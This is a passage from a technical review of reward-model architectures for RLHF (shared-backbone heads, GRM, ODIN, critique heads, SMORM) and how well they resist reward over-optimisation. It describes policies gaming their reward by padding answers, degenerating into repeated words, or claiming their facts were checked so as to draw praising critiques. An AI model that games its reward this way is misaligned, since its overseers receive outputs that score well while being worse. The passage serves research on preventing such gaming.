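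r(x, y) = min{w₁·f(x, y), w₂·f(x, y), w₃·f(x, y)}.

The backbone was a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The policy was the same size, and the gold model had 6.7 billion parameters. As in Coste and colleagues' work, the data came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and preference labels, with 25% label noise. Ahmed and colleagues compared the three heads with a single reward model and with a full ensemble of three. They ran PPO for 15 epochs, long enough to expose over-optimisation, and averaged each method's results over three seeds.

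With the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads largely prevented the fall, and their gold scores were similar to those of the full ensemble. The heads also needed less training, with one pass over the preference data instead of three for each member of the full ensemble. When each member was trained for only one pass, the full ensemble no longer prevented over-optimisation.

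This is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, one backbone size and one number of heads. Ahmed and colleagues list no KL penalty weight among their PPO settings, although Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble stopped over-optimisation with a small penalty and only reduced it without one. Ahmed and colleagues also justify using three heads by saying that earlier work found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues did find a gain from the fourth. Since extra heads add so little computation, a comparison of three, ten and thirty would have been informative.

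Taking the minimum across heads has a further problem when the heads learn from preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so it doesn't fix the level of a head's scores on each prompt. One head could score every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the other heads do, and it would then never supply the minimum on that prompt. Heads on a shared backbone can have this problem too. Each training pair changes a head's weights only along the difference in features, f(chosen) − f(rejected), so a weight on a feature that both responses always share, such as the topic of the prompt, keeps its random starting value. These values differ between heads, so they shift each head's scores by a different amount on each prompt.

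Eisenstein and colleagues correct this by adding a small penalty to the loss,

η [r(chosen) + r(rejected)]²,

with η = 0.01, which pulls the two scores towards a common centre of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, applies the same kind of penalty to every head on a shared backbone. Ahmed and colleagues mention only the Bradley–Terry loss. Anyone who takes a minimum over preference heads should include the penalty, or at least check how often each head supplies the minimum. Heads trained on absolute ratings do not need it.

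### How much averaging helps when errors are correlated

Suppose that each of k heads has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two heads have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

(1/k²) [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

For three heads and ρ = 0.2, this is 0.47σ², so averaging removes about half of the error variance. For ρ = 0.9 it is 0.93σ², so averaging removes only about 7%. More heads would not help much in the second case, because the first term does not depend on k. Even a thousand heads would leave 0.90σ².

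When the heads' errors are correlated, the spread of their scores also underestimates the error. The expected sample variance of the scores is (1 − ρ)σ². With ρ = 0.9 this is 0.1σ², about a ninth of the error variance of their average. Taking the minimum is also less conservative for the same reason. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.76σ below their mean for ρ = 0.2, but only 0.27σ below it for ρ = 0.9.

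Ahmed and colleagues do not report how strongly their heads' errors were correlated. The closest measurement is in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), which tested whether disagreement between ensemble members predicts the ensemble's error. Gleave and Irving labelled pairs of summaries with an existing reward model, so they knew the correct preference probabilities, and trained ensembles on those labels. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variance in error. In a separate test with human labels, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement was no better than labelling random pairs.

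Gleave and Irving gave every ensemble member its own full copy of the pretrained model and fine-tuned all its layers, in most experiments on a different random half of the data, although Ahmed and colleagues describe the result as one about linear heads on a shared backbone. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were still too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Heads that share everything except the last layer can differ even less, so their disagreement would probably predict error less well on the same task. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their own heads may have done better because their data was more open-ended.

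### Adapters and merged experts

One way to make the members differ more is to let each modify the backbone slightly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds small trainable matrices, together called an adapter, to the layers of a frozen network. If each member has its own adapter as well as its own head, the heads no longer receive the same features. The adapters add few parameters, but each needs its own pass through the backbone, so scoring takes about as much computation as with a full ensemble.

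*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs with three members each and a 7-billion-parameter backbone. After PPO, the policy trained against the adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and the one trained against linear heads scored 4.20 ± 0.10. The gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in either score. The training schedules also differed, because the adapter ensemble's backbone and heads were first trained jointly on one dataset and its adapters were then trained on another. The result therefore favours adapters only weakly, and the difference in schedule may explain some of the gap.

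Adapters do not guarantee diversity either. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai and colleagues (2024) found that disagreement among ordinary adapters rose quickly early in policy training and then did little to separate good responses from over-optimised ones. Disagreement rose more steadily when they added a loss term that pushes the adapters' matrices towards different directions. Training a policy on the mean score of these adapters still led to over-optimisation, but subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation prevented it on a summarisation task. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between the mean and a similar penalised score, so the value of a penalty seems to depend on the ensemble and the task.

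A recent alternative uses several networks during training and only one afterwards. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies the feed-forward layers of a language model into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, while a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven. After the model is trained on preferences, the experts' parameters are combined in a weighted average to produce a reward model of the original size. In a test with a 1.1-billion-parameter backbone, the merged model was as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long. Training took about two hours, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble.

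The merged models led to higher gold scores than an ordinary reward model, but the scores still declined after their peak. Comparisons with an ensemble that averaged four full models gave mixed results. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model used as the judge, preferred the policy from the six-expert version in 22.0% of comparisons and the ensemble's policy in 17.6%, with ties in the rest. For the four-expert version, the figures were 11.8% and 17.1%. Fu and Xue did not compare their method with linear heads on a shared backbone, which would be about as fast. Merging also leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

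Disagreement among heads is also useful outside policy training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains several small networks as heads on a frozen backbone and uses the spread of their scores to decide which responses to send for labelling. For such designs, the starting model may matter more than the method of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* found that model size and initialisation had the largest effects in its comparisons, and recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

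### Errors that every head shares

Linear heads can give a useful warning in one situation. Suppose the backbone has two features. The first, which reflects length, often differs between the two responses in a training pair, and longer responses usually win. The second never differs within a pair. All three heads learn a weight of 1 on the first feature, but on the second they keep their random starting weights of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6. They then score four new responses as follows:

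| Response | Features | Head scores | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and true | (2, 0) | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unusual | (2, 3) | 3.5, 1.7, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Padded | (5, 0) | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fluent but false | (2, 0) | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 |

The unusual response differs from the others along a feature that the training pairs did not constrain, so the heads disagree and the minimum of their scores is low. This could explain some of the benefit that Ahmed and colleagues observed. Disagreement is a weaker signal when the training data constrain most directions. With fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in a head's weights, so the heads cannot settle in different local minima, and training on the same labels moves them towards the same fit. *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps each head close to its own starting weights, which helps to preserve their differences.

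The padded response gets the highest score because all the heads learned the same false rule from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this kind of failure even with separately pretrained models, so different starting weights in the last layer are unlikely to prevent it.

The false response has the same features as the true one, so each head gives the two responses equal scores, and no way of combining the heads' scores can separate the responses. This is also true of heads with hidden layers, because they receive only these features. A full ensemble with different pretraining seeds might separate the two responses, since each member computes its own features. With a single backbone, only training that changes the features can separate them.

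## Heads used in training and then dropped: text generation and length

A developer can change a backbone's features by training a second head on a different task alongside the reward head. This auxiliary head affects the reward only through the features, so the developer can delete it after training, and scoring a response then takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. Researchers have tried this with heads that generate text, track the length of a response or write critiques.

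### Sharing one network between policy and reward model

Ziegler and colleagues started their policy and reward model from the same language model, and tried to keep the two as a single network, with one head for writing text and another for scoring it. Reinforcement learning would serve as an auxiliary task for the reward model. They hoped this would improve the reward model and keep it strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. The two tasks could also share one forward pass.

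Several attempts failed because the amounts of data were unequal. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward but two million episodes for the policy, or about 33 episodes per label. If they used each label once, the reward head would have no new data for most of the policy's training, while the policy's updates kept changing the features the head used. If they repeated the labels often enough to keep up, the reward model overfitted. They describe the failure without giving scores, so it is unclear how close the shared network came to working. They eventually trained two separate networks and used each label once.

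An auxiliary task that reuses the preference data avoids this imbalance, because every preference pair then supplies an example for both heads.

### GRM: keeping the text-generation head

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* introduces the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the new reward head. During reward training, the original layer is still trained to generate text, so that the backbone keeps the features needed for it.

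The reason for wanting this is that a new head can damage old features. The reward head starts with random weights, while the backbone has already learned useful features from a huge amount of text. For one preference pair, gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two feature vectors in proportion to

chosen: +(1 − p)w  and  rejected: −(1 − p)w,

where w is the head's weight vector and p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Early in training w is still close to its random starting value, so the push is in a largely arbitrary direction. Suppose that the backbone has one feature for correctness and one for formality, and that the new head happens to weight them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss then pushes on the formality feature nine times as hard. The backbone may learn to raise that feature on the kinds of response that won in the training data, whether or not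 they are formal. On unfamiliar text the feature may still reflect real formality, and the score will partly follow it.

Yang, Ding and colleagues, who developed GRM, took this idea from Kumar and colleagues, who had shown in theory and in computer vision experiments that a random head can distort pretrained features. GRM's training loss is

(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss,

with α usually 0.01. They tried three text-generation losses. In the formulas below, π is the probability that the text head gives to a whole response, and β is 0.1.

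- The DPO variant applies the DPO loss to the text head, with the original language model as the fixed reference.
- A second variant drops the reference model to save memory: −log σ(β log [π(chosen)/π(rejected)]).
- The SFT variant, named after supervised fine-tuning, only makes the chosen response more probable: −log σ(β log π(chosen)).

The usual fine-tuning loss is −log π(chosen). For long responses, the SFT variant is nearly the same loss on a smaller scale. If log π(chosen) is −200, the usual loss is 200 and the SFT variant gives almost exactly 20. This difference in scale fits the paper's finding that the usual loss needed a lower weight, α = 0.001, to get results about as good as before. Both α = 0 and α = 0.1 gave lower accuracy on unfamiliar data than values in between.

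For their main comparison, Yang, Ding and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on samples from Unified-Feedback. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two out-of-distribution test sets. One, HHH-Alignment, tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the other contains human preferences between answers to MT-Bench questions. The GRM rows show the SFT variant for the two larger samples.

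| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
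| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The evidence for feature distortion is the comparison at 8,000 pairs. Ordinary training improved accuracy on familiar data but left the model 3.7 points behind the frozen backbone on HHH-Alignment, though the two were level on MT-Bench. The frozen model also had a head with a hidden layer, while the ordinary model had a linear one, so freezing the backbone may not explain the whole gap. With more data, the ordinary model outperformed the frozen one on every test.

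With 400,000 training pairs, GRM gained 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on the familiar Unified-Feedback data. With 40,000 pairs, it beat an ordinary model trained on ten times as much data on both out-of-distribution sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. An ensemble of three reward models trained on 400,000 pairs came close to GRM on HHH-Alignment, with 76.8, and slightly ahead on MT-Bench, with 73.7, but it needs three times as much computation to score a response.

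The choice of text loss hardly mattered with 400,000 pairs. With 40,000, the SFT variant, which also needs the least compute, did best (78.7 on HHH-Alignment), followed by DPO without a reference model (76.6) and full DPO (71.6).

GRM's default reward head has a hidden layer, which could account for some of its lead over the ordinary model. Yang, Ding and colleagues also tested a GRM with a linear head on RewardBench. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, it raised the average score from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 pairs and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000, so the gains do not depend on the larger head. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 400,000 pairs, the results were closer, with the linear GRM scoring 71.5 and the ensemble 71.0.

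### From an adversarial policy to a text loss

Yang, Ding and colleagues also give GRM a theoretical motivation, which starts from an imaginary opponent. The reward model should fit the preference data while leaving little to gain for a policy that optimises against it:

minimise over r:  reward loss(r) + γ max over π { E_π[r] − β KL(π, ρ) },

where π is now the opponent's policy, ρ is the original language model and γ sets how much the opponent counts. For any reward r, the opponent's best policy has a known form,

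π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

so an expression in r can become an expression in π*. Yang, Ding and colleagues make this substitution in two places.

1. They split the reward loss into shares of 1 − α and α, and rewrite the smaller share in terms of π*. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the result is the DPO loss.
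2. The most that the opponent can achieve is β times the average of log Z(x). If the chosen responses have an average reward of zero, this equals −β times the average of log [π*/ρ] over those responses. Making it small means making the chosen responses more probable under π*, which is supervised fine-tuning.

The practical loss departs from this argument in several ways. The Bradley–Terry loss does not force the rewards of chosen responses to average zero. The derivation also includes both the DPO and SFT terms and ties the DPO term's weight to α, but each practical variant keeps only one term and sets its weight freely.

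GRM departs most from the derivation by replacing π* with the text head. In the derivation, π* is the policy implied by the reward, so changing one changes the other. The text head has its own weights and shares only the features with the reward head, so it can make the chosen responses more probable while the reward head still overrates some response that a real policy would find. The adversarial argument therefore suggests which losses to try, but it doesn't guarantee that GRM will prevent over-optimisation.

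Two further experiments suggest that GRM works mainly by protecting features. In one, Yang, Ding and colleagues removed the text head and added a term to the reward loss that raises the rewards of chosen responses. With 40,000 pairs, this scored 70.0 on HHH-Alignment, no better than ordinary training. But it was a weak test of the adversarial idea because they had to omit log Z(x), the term that holds rewards down in general. Computing that term requires a sum over all possible responses, which is impractical.

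In the other, more informative experiment, they trained the text head on web pages, books and academic papers instead of the chosen responses. With 400,000 preference pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 79.2, almost the same as GRM's 79.8. With 40,000 pairs it was 74.5, and the gain over ordinary training was half of GRM's. The adversarial derivation doesn't explain why text unrelated to the preferences should help. If the text head works by keeping the backbone's features from drifting, such text should help, and text that resembles the preference data should help more when that data is scarce.

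### What happened when policies optimised GRM's score

Yang, Ding and colleagues also tested GRM in gold-model experiments. They relabelled 20,000 training pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then trained proxies with 2 and 7 billion parameters on those pairs. A 2-billion-parameter policy then generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 test prompts.

With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, best-of-n raised the average gold score to about 1.5 when it used GRM and to about 0.5 when it used the ordinary reward model. Scores for some of the other methods levelled off or declined beyond 4 nats. GRM's score was still rising at 5 nats, where the experiment stopped, so its peak is unknown.

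The choice of gold model may have favoured GRM in this comparison, because the gold model and the 7-billion-parameter proxies were all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-Instruct. A method that keeps a proxy's features close to those of Mistral-7B-Instruct might also keep them closer to the gold model's features, which would make the two models' errors more alike. This can't fully explain GRM's advantage, because GRM also did better with proxies built on a different model, Gemma.

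PPO was a harder test because Yang, Ding and colleagues used no KL penalty. Gold scores for the baseline methods began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose. With GRM, both scores rose throughout training, which was one pass over 20,000 prompts. When GPT-4o compared the final policies on 100 prompts, the policy trained with GRM beat the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 68% of cases with the smaller reward models (and lost in 27%) and in 73% with the larger ones (and lost in 21%).

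Sample outputs illustrate the fall in gold scores. In one conversation, a user with little experience asked how to launch a simple kite. The policy trained on an ordinary reward model described the conversation in the third person and advised the user to do some research. The policy trained on the minimum of three reward models produced a long string of repeated, meaningless words. The GRM policy and the policy trained on the average of the three reward models both gave instructions.

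In another test, they flipped 25% of the training labels. Most baselines over-optimised more severely than before, while GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and declined little afterwards. Random flips are easy to create, but real annotators' errors follow patterns, such as favouring long answers. Preserving features would not necessarily stop a reward head from learning a consistent pattern in the labels.

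The experiments also suggest that a reward model can be more accurate and still be over-optimised. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be less confident in each label, raised the RewardBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2 to 72.1. In the gold-model experiments, which used 20,000 pairs, reward models trained with label smoothing did worse than the other baselines, and their gold scores fell quickly under both best-of-n and PPO.

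There is direct evidence that GRM reduces over-optimisation, but it comes from GRM's own developers and covers only best-of-n up to 5 nats and one pass of PPO. Both GRM and the length-based method described next did less well in later experiments on joint training.

### ODIN: a head for length

Unlike feature preservation, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) targets a particular flaw, the bias towards long responses. The longer response had won in 66% of the pairs in its test data.

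ODIN has two linear heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). During training, the preference loss applies to their sum:

−log σ( [r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen)] − [r_Q(rejected) + r_L(rejected)] ).

Another loss moves length into one head and out of the other. For the responses in a training batch, with L as the number of tokens in each, it is

|corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L),

where corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's score rises exactly in line with length and the quality head's score has no correlation with it. A third loss, |w_Q·w_L|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle, so that they read different directions in the features. Both extra losses could be reduced by shrinking w_Q to zero, and Chen and colleagues prevent this by normalising the weights.

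The length head is useful in training because it can account for labels that length alone explains. Suppose that a labeller preferred a long, mediocre answer to a short, better one. ODIN might score them like this:

| Response | Quality head | Length head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (preferred) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Short | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The sum gives the label a probability of 71%. A model with only a quality head would have to raise the long answer's quality score to fit the same label. During policy training, ODIN uses only r_Q, so the short answer gets a higher reward. Chen and colleagues discard the length head because the policy could otherwise still increase its reward by padding its answers.

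ODIN and an ordinary reward model both started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and were trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written and human-ranked conversations. Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree and is 0 when they are unrelated. Between reward and length, it was 0.422 for the ordinary model and 0.008 for ODIN. ODIN's accuracy on held-out preferences was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

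This nearly complete loss of correlation overstates the change. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer response won and pairs in which the shorter one did:

| Reward model | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Together with the 66% share, these figures imply that the ordinary model favoured the longer response in about 78% of all pairs and ODIN's quality head in about 73%. ODIN still favoured longer responses more often than human labellers, who did so in 66% of pairs.

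The two findings are compatible because the correlation is taken over responses to many different prompts. For example, one prompt might have responses of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1.0 and 2.0, and another might have responses of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length across all four responses is zero, yet on each prompt the longer response scores one point higher. Adding the same amount to every score on a prompt doesn't change the preference loss, so training can satisfy the length loss by lowering the scores on prompts with long answers, without increasing the preference loss. A policy would still score higher by giving longer answers to each prompt. Measuring the correlation within prompts as well as across them would help detect this problem when building a length head.

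Policies trained with ODIN improved, so the remaining reduction in length bias was still useful. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 is itself biased towards length, so they plotted the results against average answer length and looked for the best result at each length. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's best results always beat the ordinary reward model's, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic. The ordinary reward model had more tuning, including runs that capped the reward or subtracted a penalty for each token.

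Eight college students also compared answers from policies with similar average lengths. They preferred answers from policies trained with ODIN to answers from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, by a margin that grew with average length. Each comparison used 60 prompts, so the evidence is modest, but it isn't affected by GPT-4's biases.

Chen and colleagues trained policies against the reward but did not plot quality against KL divergence or use a gold model. Their results show that a policy can reach higher quality at a given length, but not how far one can optimise ODIN's reward before quality falls.

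The method is limited mainly because someone must name the bias in advance and measure it for every response. Length is easy to measure because a program can count tokens. A flattery head would need a flattery score for each training response, and the quality head would lose only what that score captured. A policy that gains less from padding may learn another, unlisted flaw, such as a confident tone or needless bullet points. Removing a correlation can also remove something valuable, because some questions need long answers. Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

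### Language heads that learn to write critiques

GRM's text head learns to write responses. A language head can instead learn to explain what is good or bad about a response, which pushes the backbone to encode details that a preference label leaves out. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to judge edited images. The reward model takes as input an original image, an instruction such as "replace the dog with a rabbit", and the edited result.

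For each of 200,000 examples from an existing preference dataset, GPT-5 wrote a critique that identified the edited regions and justified the score already assigned to the edit. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model then learned to rank edits with one head and to write the critiques with another. The loss is (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × language loss, as in GRM, but with α = 0.7. Scoring uses only the ranking head.

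Their control experiments show which properties of the critiques matter. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of image judgements, in per cent.

| Language head learns to write | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ranking only) | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written to justify the score | 85.1 | 69.3 |
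| Critiques shuffled between examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |

Neutral captions gave about half of the gain on both benchmarks, so some of the benefit comes just from describing the images. Most of the gain remained when GPT-5 did not see the score, so the critiques probably did more than repeat the label in words. Shuffled critiques made results much worse, whereas unrelated web text helped in GRM. Unlike that text, a shuffled critique makes false statements about the image the model is given, and a weight of 0.7 gives those statements a lot of influence.

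Yang, Long and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the features, a measure of how many directions they spread over. It was 46.9 with ranking alone, 78.7 with captions and 91.8 with critiques. A wider spread gives the ranking head more distinct features to use, but effective rank does not show whether the extra directions carry information about quality.

Yang, Long and colleagues then trained an image-editing model by reinforcement learning against each reward. On GEdit-Bench, a benchmark of editing tasks, its score rose from 6.42 to 7.24 with the ranking-only reward and to 7.42 with the critique-trained one. On a second benchmark, it rose from 3.44 to 3.67 and 3.94 respectively. Three repeated runs with the critique-trained reward gave similar gains. The policy therefore benefited from the better reward model, but they did not continue training until quality fell, so over-optimisation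 remains untested. They also did not test the method on language-model responses.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Critic-RM, which, by contrast, keeps its language head after training. For each response, the language head first generates a critique. The reward head then takes the prompt, response and critique as input and produces the score, so the critique influences the reward.

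The critiques for training come from the same 70-billion-parameter model that becomes the reward model, so no stronger teacher is needed. The model writes ten critiques of each response in a preference pair, each with a score from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep only the pairs in which the preferred response has the higher average score, then have the model either summarise the ten critiques or select the best two. The model learns only to write critiques in the first pass over the data and shifts towards predicting rewards during the second, because reward models tend to overfit when they see preference pairs repeatedly. Keeping the balance between the two tasks constant, or learning rewards before critiques, gave worse results.

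On RewardBench, an ordinary reward model with the same backbone and training data scored 86.4, while Critic-RM scored 89.6 with summarised critiques and 90.5 with selected ones. With a tenth of the data, the ordinary model scored 81.5 and both versions of Critic-RM scored about 87.6. Averaging the rewards from 32 critiques per response raised the full-data scores to 90.5 and 91.0, mostly through better results on reasoning and safety, but took far more computation. Some of the improvement may come from filtering, since Yu and colleagues found that removing the inconsistent pairs also helped an ordinary reward model.

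Their tests measure the accuracy of scores and the quality of critiques, but don't train a policy against the reward. A policy might exploit such a model in a new way, by writing responses that draw favourable critiques. For example, if a response states that every fact in it was checked, the language head could generate a critique praising its accuracy, and the reward head would then base its score partly on that praise.

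## Training a preference head and a rating head together

SMORM (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) trains a preference head and a rating head together on one backbone. Zhang and colleagues wanted each kind of label to make up for a weakness in the other. Preference pairs are plentiful but don't record why one response was preferred, while good attribute ratings are scarce, and a model trained on them alone often scores responses less accurately. Unlike ODIN's length head, the rating head doesn't target one known flaw, and its output can remain part of the reward after training.

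### The procedure

1. Remove the output layer of a pretrained language model, so that the last hidden state serves as the feature vector f(x, y), with d numbers.
2. Attach two linear heads. The preference head has d weights, w_S, and outputs one score. The rating head has d weights for each of k attributes, written w₁ to w_k, and outputs k scores.
3. Assemble a preference dataset, with a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt, and a rating dataset, with k ratings for each response.
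4. At each step, draw examples from both datasets, compute the loss below, and update the backbone and both heads.

loss = average over pairs of −log σ(w_S·[f(x, chosen) − f(x, rejected)]) + λ × average over rated responses of Σₖ (wₖ·f(x, y) − ratingₖ)²

No term in the loss uses both a preference and a rating for the same response, so the two datasets can have entirely different prompts. But in their first over-optimisation experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in their preference data, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They also tried deriving the preference pairs from the ratings, which suits a developer who has ratings but no preference data.

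Their published settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Backbone | Gemma (2 billion parameters) or Mistral (7 billion) |
| Weight of the rating loss, λ | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a cosine schedule |
| Warm-up | first 3% of steps |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Optimiser | AdamW |

One pass over 40,000 pairs at this batch size takes 2,500 steps, of which the first 75 are warm-up. Training on 40,000 samples took about 16 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

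The trained model can supply a reward in three ways. Suppose it gives the good answer about the blue sky a preference score of 2.0 and predicted ratings of 3.2, 3.5, 3.8, 1.5 and 1.0.

| Mode | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SMORM-F | preference score only | 2.0 |
| SMORM-L | mean of the predicted ratings | 2.6 |
| SMORM-M | average of the two heads | 2.3 |

SMORM-F uses the rating head only during training. The SMORM-M score of 2.3 is the average of the preference score, 2.0, and the mean of the five rating outputs, 2.6. Averaging all six outputs equally would give 2.5 and reduce the preference head's weight from a half to a sixth, so anyone reproducing the method should state which average they used.

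### One gradient step by hand

Suppose the backbone has two features, with f(chosen) = (2, 1) and f(rejected) = (1, 2). The preference head has weights (1, 0), so it scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected response 1. The rating head has a single attribute with weights (0.5, 1). An annotator gave the chosen response a 3, and nobody rated the rejected response. The rating head predicts 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 for the chosen response, which is one point too low.

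With λ = 1, the gradients with respect to f(chosen) are:

preference: (σ(2 − 1) − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.27, 0)

rating: 2 × (2 − 3) × (0.5, 1) = (−1, −2)

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so both losses raise the first feature. Only the rating loss raises the second, because the preference head gives that feature no weight. On f(rejected), the preference gradient is (0.27, 0) and there is no rating gradient. A step of size 0.1 has the following effect:

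| | f(chosen) | f(rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) |
| After, preference loss only | (2.03, 1) | (0.97, 2) | (1.05, −1) |
| After, both losses | (2.13, 1.2) | (0.97, 2) | (1.15, −0.8) |

A real update changes the backbone's weights and moves the features only indirectly, so the features of other responses move as well.

The same step also updates the heads' weights. The preference head's gradient is −0.27 × (1, −1), so its weight on the second feature becomes negative, because the rejected response has more of that feature. But the rating loss has just narrowed the difference between the two responses on that feature from 1 to 0.8, so the next update will push the weight down less. The rating therefore changes what the preference head learns, even though that head isn't trained on the rating directly.

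Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a Bradley–Terry update depends on how far apart the two feature vectors are as well as on how wrong the predicted ranking is. For the preference head's own weights, the size is exactly

(1 − p) × ‖f(chosen) − f(rejected)‖,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Two programs that differ by one bug may have nearly the same features, and the pair then produces a weak update even if the model ranks them wrongly. On RewardBench, pairs in the reasoning category had the closest features and the smallest gradients.

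Ratings don't fully solve this problem. If the rating head predicts 2.5 for both programs and their true ratings are 4 and 1, the two gradients push nearly the same backbone weights in opposite directions and mostly cancel. The remaining gradient is larger than the preference loss's because its multiplier is 3 instead of 0.5. Xie and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, dividing each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' features, relative to a running average of such distances. This raised scores on RewardBench's reasoning category by more than 5%. They tested it on reward models with one head, but the correction averages close to 1, so adding it to SMORM should not greatly change the balance between the two losses.

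A preference head can also read both candidates at once. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, has heads for task progress, success and preference on one backbone, and its preference head compares two video recordings in a single pass. On unfamiliar data, this gave a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.655, compared with 0.325 for a Bradley–Terry loss. On text, however, a language model that Wang and colleagues trained to read two responses and name the better one scored 90.0 on RewardBench, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. A head that compares two candidates also can't score a single response, so a policy would have to get its reward from another head.

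### Mutual learning and explicit exchange

The two heads in SMORM learn from each other only through their shared features. If a programmer blocks the rating loss's gradient from entering the backbone, the preference head trains as if the rating head did not exist, while the rating head fits whatever features the preference loss produces. Comparing this control with full joint training shows how much the ratings contribute to the preference score.

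Other methods exchange information explicitly. In Collaborative Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Two Minds Better Than One*, two separate reward models screen each other's training data for wrong labels. For each batch of preference pairs:

1. Each model computes the probability it gives to every recorded choice, σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).
2. Each model selects the pairs with the highest probabilities. It keeps a share 1 − η of the batch, where η is the developer's estimate of the fraction of wrong labels.
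3. Each model updates its weights on the pairs that the other one selected.

The training order also runs from easy pairs to hard ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested the method with 3-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. After they flipped 40% of the training labels, the method's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.4%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Without added flips, the figures were 77.6% and 66.5%, which they take as a sign that the original data already contains many wrong labels. Letting each model select its own training pairs worked less well, probably because this reinforces the model's own errors.

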